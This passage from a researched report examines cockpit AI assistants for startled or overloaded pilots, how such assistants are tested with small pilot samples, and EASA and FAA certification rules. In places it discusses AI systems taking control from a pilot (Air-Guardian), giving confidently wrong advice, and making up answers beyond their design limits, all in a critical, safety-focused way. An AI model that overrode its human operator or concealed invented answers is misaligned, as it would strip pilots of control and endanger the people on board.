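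The pilots knew they were in no danger, so startle is probably stronger when the danger is real. The startle result is also a correlation based on the pilots' own ratings, and pilots who were struggling may have rated themselves as more startled.

### Short recovery routines

Airlines teach pilots short routines for regaining their composure. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one called COOL: calm down, observe, outline, lead. The pilot takes a deep breath and relaxes, calls out the basic instrument readings, forms an idea of the problem, and makes and follows a plan.

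Twelve of 24 airline pilots learned COOL. Each pilot then flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft through four emergencies, and the researchers checked their actions against set criteria.

| Average share of criteria met | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a roll | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions, such as leaving damaged flaps alone | 60% | 34% |

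The pilots with COOL made significantly better decisions but flew significantly worse in the first moments. In one emergency, cargo slid towards the tail and pitched the nose up. Recordings survived for eight of the COOL pilots who let the nose rise too far. Five of the eight began calling out readings before they had recovered, although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first. In PsyPost's *A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* (2020), Landman said that some pilots found even this routine too complex and distracting.

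Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, therefore tried a shorter routine, "aviate, breathe, check", with 25 airline pilots. After the cargo emergency, pilots rated its usefulness at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for COOL in the earlier experiment. But the COOL pilots had used a five-point scale, and the paper doesn't explain how their scores were converted. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports that pilots applied ABC more often than COOL after sudden upsets, but that ABC had no significant effect on their flying, stress or mental effort. ABC is easier to use, but has not yet proved as helpful as COOL for decisions.

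Airline pilots shorten such routines themselves. According to Halldale's *First Look*, several who used a similar method at work found it too long, and they used the steps for sitting back and relaxing their muscles significantly less than the other steps.

### What a startled pilot can use

These experiments tested training, not displays, so any design rules drawn from them are inferences. They suggest that a display should show more information as the pilot recovers. The times below are rough, and a continuing threat would extend them.

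| Time after the event | What the pilot can probably manage | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | Practised control movements, with more mistakes than usual | Attitude, speed and height in their usual places; at most one action |
| Up to about a minute | One short message at a time | The main problem in a few words |
| Later, with the aircraft under control | Comparing options | Checklist, possible causes, diversion airports |

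A message such as "Left engine failed" takes up less working memory than a sentence about the probable cause. Three ranked airports are too many options for a pilot who is still stopping a roll. The layout should stay the same as in normal flight, because a pilot who is scanning the instruments less will rely on habit to find the airspeed.

Important controls should also be physical. Diarra and colleagues describe an experiment in which touchscreens were accurate and quick in normal flight but worse than conventional controls in abnormal conditions. The experiment combined startle and surprise with turbulence, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the pilots' mental state.

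### The HAIKU startle assistant

HAIKU, a European research project on AI in aviation, has developed an assistant for a startled pilot who is flying alone. It is called FOCUS, short for Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes how it is meant to work:

1. Sensors record signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats.
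2. A machine-learning model uses these signals to detect startle.
3. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking, and the software compares this with where standard procedures require them to look.
4. If the pilot is neglecting an instrument, such as the vertical speed, FOCUS highlights it. Once the pilot has looked, it moves on to the next one.
5. The pilot cancels the help when they feel back in control.

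Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped develop FOCUS, describe further features in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*. The screen edges and cockpit lighting pulse in a ten-second cycle to guide the pilot's breathing. A wristband imitates a calm heartbeat of 60 beats per minute. The pilot can also see their heart rate and a situation awareness score, with a small copy of the primary flight display that shows which areas to check.

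Five qualified pilots tried FOCUS in an A320 simulator and gave positive feedback. According to the HAIKU account, the assistant helped startled airline pilots regain awareness and control quickly in simulations of a lightning strike. Neither source gives figures. They also conflict on whether step 2, automatic startle detection, exists yet, since Causse and colleagues list it as a future addition. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether FOCUS can recognise a startled pilot by itself.

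The highlighting is the more promising part of the design because it directs the pilot back to flying the aircraft. The breathing cues could cause the same problem as COOL if they began before the pilot had recovered from an upset. FOCUS could avoid this by starting them only once the aircraft's attitude and speed are back within normal limits. The awareness score is also questionable if it measures only where the pilot looks.

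### Sensing, estimating and adapting

An adaptive system works in a loop. It senses signals from the pilot, estimates the pilot's state and changes the interface. The change then affects the pilot, and the loop starts again. Estimating the pilot's state is the difficult step, because every signal has several possible causes.

| Signal | What it may reveal | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
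| Heart rate | Startle or stress | Physical effort, illness |
| Pupil size | Arousal or mental effort | Light from outside or from the displays |
| Gaze | A neglected instrument | A good reason to look elsewhere |
| Oxygen in the brain's blood | Mental load | Head movement, breathing, pulse |
| Voice | Stress | An oxygen mask, a poor microphone |

Startle, surprise and stress also produce similar physical reactions. In Kinney and O'Hare's experiment, pilots' heart rate and pupil size increased even when they expected the engine failure, though the increases were larger when it was unexpected. A system that treats a fast heartbeat as a sign of trouble could therefore interrupt a pilot who is coping well.

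Activity in the front of the brain tends to increase as a task gets harder, then fall once the task reaches the limit of the person's capacity. The same level of activity could therefore come from a comfortable pilot or an overloaded one, so software has to combine many measurements to tell them apart.

### AdaptiveCoPilot

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete test of such a loop with pilots. Eight licensed pilots worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. Five were recreational pilots, two were fighter pilots and flight instructors, and only one flew Black Hawks.

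Under the headset, each pilot wore functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) sensors, which shine near-infrared light into the forehead and measure changes in blood oxygen. Software classified the pilot's working memory, attention and perception separately as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, received these estimates for the last ten seconds, along with the current task and where the pilot was looking. It then used 28 rules to choose how to guide the pilot.

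For an overloaded pilot, the system mainly used a ghostly hand that pointed to the right control. For an underloaded pilot, it added speech or text and gave more detail. The system gave guidance if the pilot had not started a new correct action within ten seconds of the last one.

Every pilot did the nine procedures three times, once with this adaptive guidance, once with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and once with only the checklist and an alert for errors.

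| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with the checklist | Adaptive guidance compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the optimal state | More often | More often |
| Attention in the optimal state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception in the optimal state | More often | Less often |
| Errors | About 55% more (p = .023) | No significant difference (p = .82) |
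| Time to finish | No significant difference (p = .30) | No significant difference (p = .40) |

Wen and colleagues state in the abstract and conclusion that the adaptive system reduced completion times, but their analysis doesn't support this. The increase in errors was significant, yet they don't mention it in either section. In the discussion, they suggest that the guidance made the pilots complacent, while those using the checklist had to concentrate.

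The brain results look stronger than they are. The software updated its estimates ten times a second, and the very small statistical uncertainties suggest that the analysis treated these closely related readings as independent. Technical problems also made some brain data from two of the eight pilots unusable. More importantly, the system was designed to keep its own estimate of load in the optimal range, which is of little use if the pilots make more mistakes.

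In interviews, pilots praised the system for giving the right help at the right time. One said that after an error, it showed the next step but not which step to go back to. Two Black Hawk experts considered it useful for training but unnecessary for experienced pilots in normal operations. Wen and colleagues found that the language model confused attention with perception, so a simpler program that applied the rules directly might have worked better. Nobody was startled or in danger during this preflight check, so the experiment can't show how the system would perform in an emergency.

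### Comparing gaze with a model

Gaze is easier to interpret than brain activity because it points to a particular place. FETA, a flight eye-tracking assistant described by Causse and colleagues, compares a pilot's gaze with recordings of the gaze of 16 experienced airline pilots. If the pilot neglects the airspeed for too long, a voice says "check speed". In a simulator test, five professional pilots looked more at the instruments that the voice named, but in the easier scenarios their workload rose slightly and they held their speed less accurately. Other researchers later added flight data, so that the system gave no alert when the neglected reading was normal. This greatly reduced unnecessary alerts.

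Air-Guardian, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further and can take control. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation*, its neural network uses camera images to steer towards a target. Software produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influence the network, and compares it with the pilot's gaze. The pilot steers while the two match, but the system takes over if they diverge.

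In field tests, Air-Guardian reduced the risk level of flights and reached target points more often, but the article gives no numbers. Its developers want it to step in earlier than systems that wait until the aircraft is in danger. But a difference in attention between the pilot and the network doesn't show which one is wrong. A pilot who spots a helicopter that the network has missed will look at the helicopter, and the system might respond by taking control just as the pilot needs to turn.

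Feedback from the tests suggested adding an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the system has control. Pilots often overlook small mode labels, so an indicator alone would probably not be enough. A safer first version would highlight what the network is attending to and leave the steering to the pilot.

### When the estimate is wrong

If startle is as rare as most hazards, most detections will be false, as with the fuel-leak alerts. For example, if startle occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of cases but also triggers on 1% of other flights, only about 9% of its activations would be correct. A false detection that sets off a pulsing light during a normal approach might only be annoying, but one that removes information from the display could be dangerous.

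Speed is another problem. According to the HAIKU account, a startle response usually lasts about 20 seconds. A system that needs ten seconds of data, as AdaptiveCoPilot does, would start to help when the response was about half over. Using less data would make it faster, but a cough or a turn of the head would be more likely to distort its reading.

The loop can also become unstable. If the system removes text because the pilot is overloaded, the pilot's workload may fall, which brings the text back and raises the workload again. A designer can prevent this by changing the display only after the new workload level has lasted for some time, but this adds more delay. A pilot under stress also looks for information where it was before the display changed.

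Even with a correct estimate of the pilot's state, it can be unclear what to change. AdaptiveCoPilot relies on visual cues when the pilot is overloaded. These would suit a pilot who is on the radio better than one who is flying by hand, but switching to speech is risky because busy pilots can miss sounds.

Pilots also differ in how they respond. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, more experienced pilots slowed down less. AdaptiveCoPilot measures each pilot's resting signals before it starts, and an airline system would probably need something similar. It might not be able to keep learning about the pilot after that, because EASA's proposed rules would at first prevent safety-related AI from learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

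According to the HAIKU account, pilots may object to having this data recorded, because they need to be medically fit to keep their licences. A sensor meant to detect stress might also pick up a heart problem. Processing the signals on board and deleting them after the flight would help, though developers and accident investigators would want to keep them.

### Fixed layouts and manual control

The alternative is a fixed layout that the pilot can simplify. One physical button could reduce the screens to flight path, engines, fuel and the most urgent procedure, and a second press would restore the rest. The pilot would know exactly what the button does and could practise using it. This design would need no sensors on the pilot's body.

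Its weakness is that a startled pilot may not think of pressing it, so the default layout must already be usable under stress. The aircraft can also simplify the display after certain events, such as an engine failure, by following a published rule like those that inhibit alerts during take-off. Chen and colleagues found that losing an engine slowed pilots more than even a large difference in startle. This favours automatic simplification, since the aircraft already detects engine failures.

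In the US Army experiment, which estimated workload from the pilots' tasks instead of physical measurements, pilots understood the situation better when they chose whether to accept a change. A system that senses the pilot could also suggest the simpler layout and let the pilot decide whether to accept it. It could also add a highlight without moving or removing anything, so that a wrong estimate would do less harm.

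Sensors may be more useful for slower changes such as drowsiness. A system has minutes to detect that a pilot is falling asleep during cruise, and it can respond by asking that pilot a question or calling the other pilot, rather than rearranging a display in an emergency.

### Detecting a poor decision

Objective HF-07 in EASA's concept paper calls for an AI system that can detect poor decision-making in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist the pilot. EASA expects the system to recognise such situations from the phase of flight, how fast the pilot is operating the controls, or stress in the pilot's voice. It should then predict the outcome of the decision, find a better option and present it early enough for the pilot to act.

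EASA acknowledges that a poor decision is hard to define. A decision can be judged only against the goals and the information the pilot had at the time. Most decisions in flight don't need to be perfect, because pilots can correct them later. The pilot may also have information the system lacks. Without the second officer's report of fuel pouring from the wing, an assistant on Qantas 32 might have classed the refusal to transfer fuel as a mistake. Measuring stress in the pilot's voice doesn't solve this, because how strained a pilot sounds doesn't reliably indicate whether a decision is right.

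The objective is easier to achieve where pilots have already agreed on the criteria. HARVIS, another assistant that Causse and colleagues describe, monitors an approach and suggests a go-around if the speed, descent path or aircraft configuration is too far from its target. In an A320 simulator, seven professional pilots made significantly more accurate and timely go-around decisions with HARVIS, but their overall workload did not fall significantly.

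Another system, the Cognitive Shadow, learns how a pilot usually decides and warns when a new decision doesn't fit. In a test with three experienced pilots, its models of individual pilots predicted about 89% of decisions on whether to continue an unstable approach. But an unusual decision isn't necessarily a poor one, and a pilot who regularly continues bad approaches would train the system to treat that as normal.

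Even when the problem is clear, there is little time to act. Asiana 214 was descending at 1,200 feet per minute when it was at 500 feet, and at that rate an aircraft reaches the ground in 25 seconds. In that time the system must detect the problem and alert the crew, the crew must understand the alert and apply power, and the engines must respond. A list of alternatives would take too long to read, and the crew would be likely to dispute a message that said "poor decision". "Too slow, engines idle: go around" gives them two facts they can check at a glance and one action to take.

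## How cockpit interfaces are tested and approved

Seven pilots tested the go-around assistant HARVIS, five tested FOCUS and eight tested AdaptiveCoPilot. Developers can learn a lot from trials of this size, but to put an assistant in an airliner, a manufacturer has to convince a regulator that ordinary crews can use it safely. The manufacturer needs evidence of what pilots do when the assistant is wrong, and the regulator needs rules for judging that evidence, which are still in draft for most cockpit AI.

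### Building a test

Take an assistant that recommends diversion airports. If every recommendation in a test is good, the results can show whether the assistant saves time but not whether pilots would catch a bad one. A fuller test has at least four kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | What the assistant does | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Recommends a suitable airport | Whether pilots decide faster or better |
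| Wrong | Recommends a closed runway, with its usual confidence | Whether pilots notice and reject the advice |
| Failed openly | Goes blank and reports a fault | How well pilots finish the task alone |
| Failed silently | Keeps showing weather that is an hour old | Whether pilots notice at all |

Tests should also have pilots handle similar emergencies with the equipment they use today. In the diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues, even the baseline version had a table of airport data, so the comparison showed how much recommendations helped beyond the table, but not how much either version improved on an ordinary cockpit.

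People tend to do better in their second emergency than in their first, so half the pilots should start with the assistant and half without it. Researchers should also swap which emergency pilots face with the assistant, in case one is easier.

Wrong advice has to be rare in a test session. If half the recommendations are wrong, pilots will soon check every one, which they might not do on a normal flight. Even a single mistake can make them suspicious for the rest of the session. A pilot's response to the first wrong recommendation is therefore the most informative, and testers can observe it only once per pilot.

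Researchers should report separately how often pilots accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. The invented figures below show why one overall score isn't enough.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if 80% of the advice is right | 82% | 88% |
| Correct decisions if 99% of the advice is right | 94% | 90% |

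Design B performs better in a test where a fifth of the advice is wrong, but design A performs better in service, where almost all of it is right. B could still be safer, because accepting bad advice may take a pilot to a closed runway, while rejecting good advice may only add a few minutes of flying.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Performance, such as decision time or height errors | A good result may be luck, and a pilot may have been close to losing control |
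| NASA-TLX workload ratings | One rating at the end can hide a short peak |
| SAGAT questions | The pause disturbs the task being measured |
| Eye tracking | A pilot can look at a reading without taking it in |
| Trust questionnaires | Pilots may act differently from what they report |
| Accepting or rejecting advice | A pilot may agree with the assistant for independent reasons |

SAGAT's interruptions matter most in emergencies, because freezing the simulator halfway through a stall recovery gives the pilot thinking time that a real stall would not. Pilots can also tell from the questions which readings the researchers consider important, and may watch them more closely afterwards. Because the screens are blank during the questions, SAGAT tests memory, but a pilot who can't recall the fuel figure may still be well prepared if they know exactly where to find it.

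An alternative to freezing the simulation is to leave it running and time the pilot's answers to spoken questions, but this gives a busy pilot another task.

Asking pilots how much they trust an aid is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow it. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid they underrated. Interviews are also unreliable because pilots can misremember what they saw. Testers need a scenario with bad advice to measure how many pilots accept it, though a trust questionnaire can help explain why they did.

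### What small samples can show

When each pilot flies both with and without an assistant, researchers compare the two results for each pilot. The smallest effect that they have a good chance of detecting is roughly:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) / √n = 2.8 / √n

Here n is the number of pilots, and d is measured in standard deviations of the differences between each pilot's two results. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of size d in four experiments out of five.

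With 21 to 24 pilots, the smallest average effect an experiment can reliably detect is about 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.6). If the assistant's effect on decision time varies between pilots with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, an experiment with 24 pilots can reliably detect an average saving of about 36 seconds, but would probably miss a saving of 15 seconds.

The formula fails for very small groups, because a handful of pilots gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The third column of the table corrects for this. The last column covers tests in which no pilot follows the bad advice.

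| Pilots | Detectable effect, by the formula | Detectable effect, corrected | True rate of following bad advice could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 24 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3% |

With four pilots, a test would detect only a very large effect, one that moved the average by about two standard deviations. Effects are even harder to detect when the test compares separate groups of pilots. With eight pilots in each of two groups, as in the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, the smallest detectable difference is about 1.5 standard deviations of the pilots' individual scores.

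The last column is calculated from the chance that a run of good results is luck. If 12% of all pilots would follow the bad advice, the chance that none of 24 does so is 0.88²⁴, or about 5%. A perfect score from 24 pilots therefore can't rule out a true rate of 12%. To bring the limit down to 1%, about 300 pilots would all have to reject the advice.

Small trials are much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. A fault that affects 30% of pilots has a 76% chance of appearing at least once among four pilots, so Cranfield's trial with four pilots was worthwhile. A fault that affects 2% of pilots has only a 38% chance of appearing among 24.

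Researchers can also find effects that aren't there. If they test 20 independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Naming the main measure before the experiment prevents them from picking the one with the best result afterwards.

The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as proof that a new display does no harm. To support that claim, a developer should decide in advance how much harm is acceptable, for example a rise of five points on a 100-point workload scale. The whole confidence interval for the rise must then be below five points.

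### Who takes part, and for how long

Some problems would remain even if more pilots took part in the tests. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. Test pilots are trained to look for faults, so they may catch mistakes that a tired airline crew would miss. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong.

Pilots may rate a new assistant highly because it is new, or do badly with it because they haven't learned where things are. A one-hour session also can't show how pilots behave after an assistant has been right on 500 flights in a row and checking it feels like a waste of time. Researchers can give pilots several sessions and have the assistant give wrong advice only in the last one, but this is expensive and still gives them far less experience than a year of regular flying. The Auto-GCAS researchers followed operational pilots in the field for this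 reason.

### The existing rule on flight-crew error

Europe's certification specifications for large aeroplanes have covered design-related crew error since 2007, in CS 25.1302. The FAA adopted its own version, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. The rule has four main parts:

- (a) The crew must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
- (b) The controls and information must be clear and usable, and must show the effects of the crew's actions where safety depends on knowing them.
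- (c) The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and the crew must be able to intervene.
- (d) As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the mistakes that can reasonably be expected in service.

The first three parts are meant to prevent errors, and the fourth covers errors that still occur. The Boeing 777 has an autothrottle mode called HOLD that does not maintain the aircraft's speed. That would be hard to justify under part (c), but Boeing designed the 777 long before the rule existed.

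EASA's guidance on the rule covers controls, the presentation of information, system behaviour and error management. EASA accepts that nobody can predict the probability of a crew error. A manufacturer therefore has to show, using analysis and evaluations with pilots, that the design follows good principles, and also that crews can recover from their mistakes. It doesn't have to prove that pilots will misread a display less than once in a million flights, which no simulator experiment could establish.

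Other parts of certification still depend on assumptions about pilots. To judge how dangerous a failure is, engineers predict how the crew will recognise, interpret and respond to it. According to FlightGlobal, EASA believes these assumptions may differ from what crews do, a problem that became critical with the 737 MAX. Testing crews in a scenario where the AI is confidently wrong is one way to check such an assumption before approval.

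EASA considers 25.1302 and its guidance sufficient on their own only for Level 1A, where AI improves the information on a display. Its example is a system that helps pilots see nearby traffic. EASA reasons that such a system doesn't change how pilots work or interact with the aircraft. At Level 1B, pilots have to judge an assistant's advice, so they need explanations. At Level 2, the AI also acts, and the existing rule has to be adapted to a system that shares the work. Part (d), for instance, covers the crew's own mistakes, but a crew working with an AI must also catch the AI's mistakes.

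The evidence on automation bias doesn't fully support the line between Levels 1A and 1B, though the line is convenient for regulators. If a display highlights most nearby aircraft, pilots may stop searching for the ones it misses. Students in Skitka's study made this kind of omission error. A manufacturer of a Level 1A system would be wise to test missed detections even if no AI-specific rule requires it.

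### EASA's proposed rules

Europe's newer material consists of two concept papers and two sets of proposed rules, one of which had not been published when Ryan reported on it in September 2026.

| Document | Date | Status | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding | Levels 1 and 2, machine learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Levels 1 and 2, data-driven AI |
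| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds Level 3 and more AI techniques |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September 2026 | Applies the first proposal to each area of aviation |

A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is the draft that EASA publishes before changing its rules. EASA wrote this one in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems must now be incorporated into aviation law. The first NPA sets general standards, and the second will connect them to existing rules, such as those on aircraft design and flight operations. Ryan reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its replies to the comments.

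The concept papers aren't binding, but EASA can refer to Issue 02 in an individual certification project, so a company that applies early may have to meet parts of it.

According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the NPA's article on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, covers explanations during use, situation awareness shared between people and AI, changes in who does which task, and error management. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* adds that the NPA sets standards for the relevance, validity, detail and timing of explanations, and that users must know when they are dealing with an AI.

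Most of this repeats Issue 02. The main change is that guidance would become a specification that manufacturers have to meet. But words such as "relevant" still need a test. One developer might ask pilots whether they found an explanation relevant, while another might set the much harder test of whether it helped them reject bad advice.

Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows that EASA also moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors. It belongs there because designers can influence it and researchers can measure it.

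An airliner's alerts would still have to meet 25.1322, the certification rule on flight crew alerting. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask how an applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether people could realistically perform their assigned role in abnormal operations.

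According to 120magl, the NPA excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact. EASA counts large language models as hybrid AI, so an assistant like LeRAAT, which advises on hydraulic failures during an approach, might fall outside the first rules, depending on how serious a wrong answer could be.

### What Issue 03 adds

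EASA (2026) says Issue 03 completes the scope of its AI plan. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where people may supervise remotely or not at all.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, three of the paper's ideas affect how developers would collect evidence from crews.

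The first is a credit for "net safety benefit". If a manufacturer shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Regulators have traditionally considered only the harm that equipment does when it fails, so the credit would be fairer to a system such as Auto-GCAS, which has saved lives. But it would reward manufacturers for optimistic claims. The benefit of an advisory system depends on how pilots use it, and a trial with a dozen pilots is a weak basis for relaxing the checks on the software.

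Manufacturers could also gather experience in "shadow operations", running a system on real flights before anyone depends on it. This would produce far more data than a simulator. A diversion assistant could make thousands of recommendations, which engineers could compare with what crews decided. But if the crews don't see the recommendations, engineers can learn only how often the assistant is right, not whether pilots would follow it when it is wrong.

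At Level 3, either a remote supervisor would step in only when the system raises an alert, or a separate "operational oversight system" would monitor the flight instead. In the first arrangement, the supervisor isn't following the flight, so they can't notice a problem without an alert.

Issue 03 also covers language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. The HAIKU project's paper treats the AI Act as ruling them out for safety-critical systems. The Act contains no such outright ban, but a model that invents answers would have difficulty meeting the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements.

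### The FAA's position

The FAA set out its approach to AI in a July 2024 roadmap for safety assurance, which has no legal force. The agency favours working within the existing certification system and starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and needs different safeguards. The FAA avoids describing AI as if it were a person, so it has nothing close to EASA's language of human-AI teaming.

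The two agencies work together. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA belonged to the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon. Membership doesn't commit the FAA to adopting the result. American applicants still have to work from 25.1302 and 25.1322 for an airliner's interface, and neither mentions AI.

### The HAIKU requirements

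EASA's objectives describe what a system must achieve, but design teams need more detail. In 2025 the HAIKU project, which also developed the startle assistant FOCUS, published 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* explains that the set is deliberately broader than a regulator's and includes staff competence, well-being and how an organisation works, which can affect whether people notice an AI's mistakes.

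The paper argues that aviation can't wait for experience to reveal the problems, because AI is developing faster than electronic cockpit displays did. After airlines introduced cockpits with those displays, there was a series of accidents linked to automation before designers and trainers caught up.

To write the requirements, the project first worked out which kinds of AI are likely in aviation, then reviewed seven decades of human factors research, and turned the gaps in existing rules into requirements that designers can check. The last step was to try them on three prototypes:

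- FOCUS, for a startled pilot flying alone
- an assistant that negotiates a new destination with the crew, taking account of factors such as fuel, runway length and passengers' connections
- an assistant for a remote control tower, which carries out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them

Early results suggest that the set of 165 requirements works for designs at different stages and with different degrees of autonomy, and that design teams accept it. But the project tested its own requirements on its own prototypes, and judged them by whether they gave the teams new insights. Nobody has shown that pilots perform better with an assistant designed this way. To find out, researchers would need to have crews fly with two versions of the same assistant, only one of them revised using the requirements.

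### Objections and replies

Pilots' representatives object to the authority the rules would allow AI to have. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable, and fears that an assistant operating outside its design limits could make up an answer without telling the crew.

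EASA replies that its proposal limits how critical an AI system's function can be, forbids learning in service and requires monitoring throughout the system's life. It also treats explanations as a key part of the design. In principle, these measures address the worry about hidden limits, but the dispute about authority remains because Level 2 by definition includes systems that select and carry out actions. The association's position would rule out much of Level 2, even if a pilot could override the system.

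Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports industry concern that compliance could slow development and put European companies at a disadvantage. EASA's answer is proportionality, meaning the effort of compliance should match the risk. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes EASA's aim of "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Proportionality should help the makers of a tool that summarises notices more than the makers of an assistant for engine fires, because the assistant needs the most testing, even though it can also do the most good.

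Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035. Merlin is already seeking FAA certification for a system that flies the aircraft and talks to controllers, so American regulators may face these questions first.

Heads of training worry that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to think a problem through without it. They want a logbook of the AI's decisions that users could review later. A short simulator test can't measure how a skill fades over years, so airlines would have to keep testing crews with the assistant switched off.

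Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at an average of 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds rejected at least one, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*. Like other stated attitudes, these answers are a poor guide to what respondents would do with a working system.

Records from real flights could fill many of the gaps that small experiments leave. EASA wants AI systems to record enough data to reconstruct their inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew, both for accident investigations and to detect gradual changes in performance. With thousands of flights, an airline could count how often crews accept wrong advice, but the same records would also identify the pilots who accepted it. The European Cockpit Association insists that companies use pilots' data only with pilots' collective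 consent, and never for punishment or commercial gain. Airlines that already analyse flight data for safety commonly remove pilots' names first. Records from an AI assistant would need at least that protection, because pilots who fear blame for overruling the AI have a reason to follow it.
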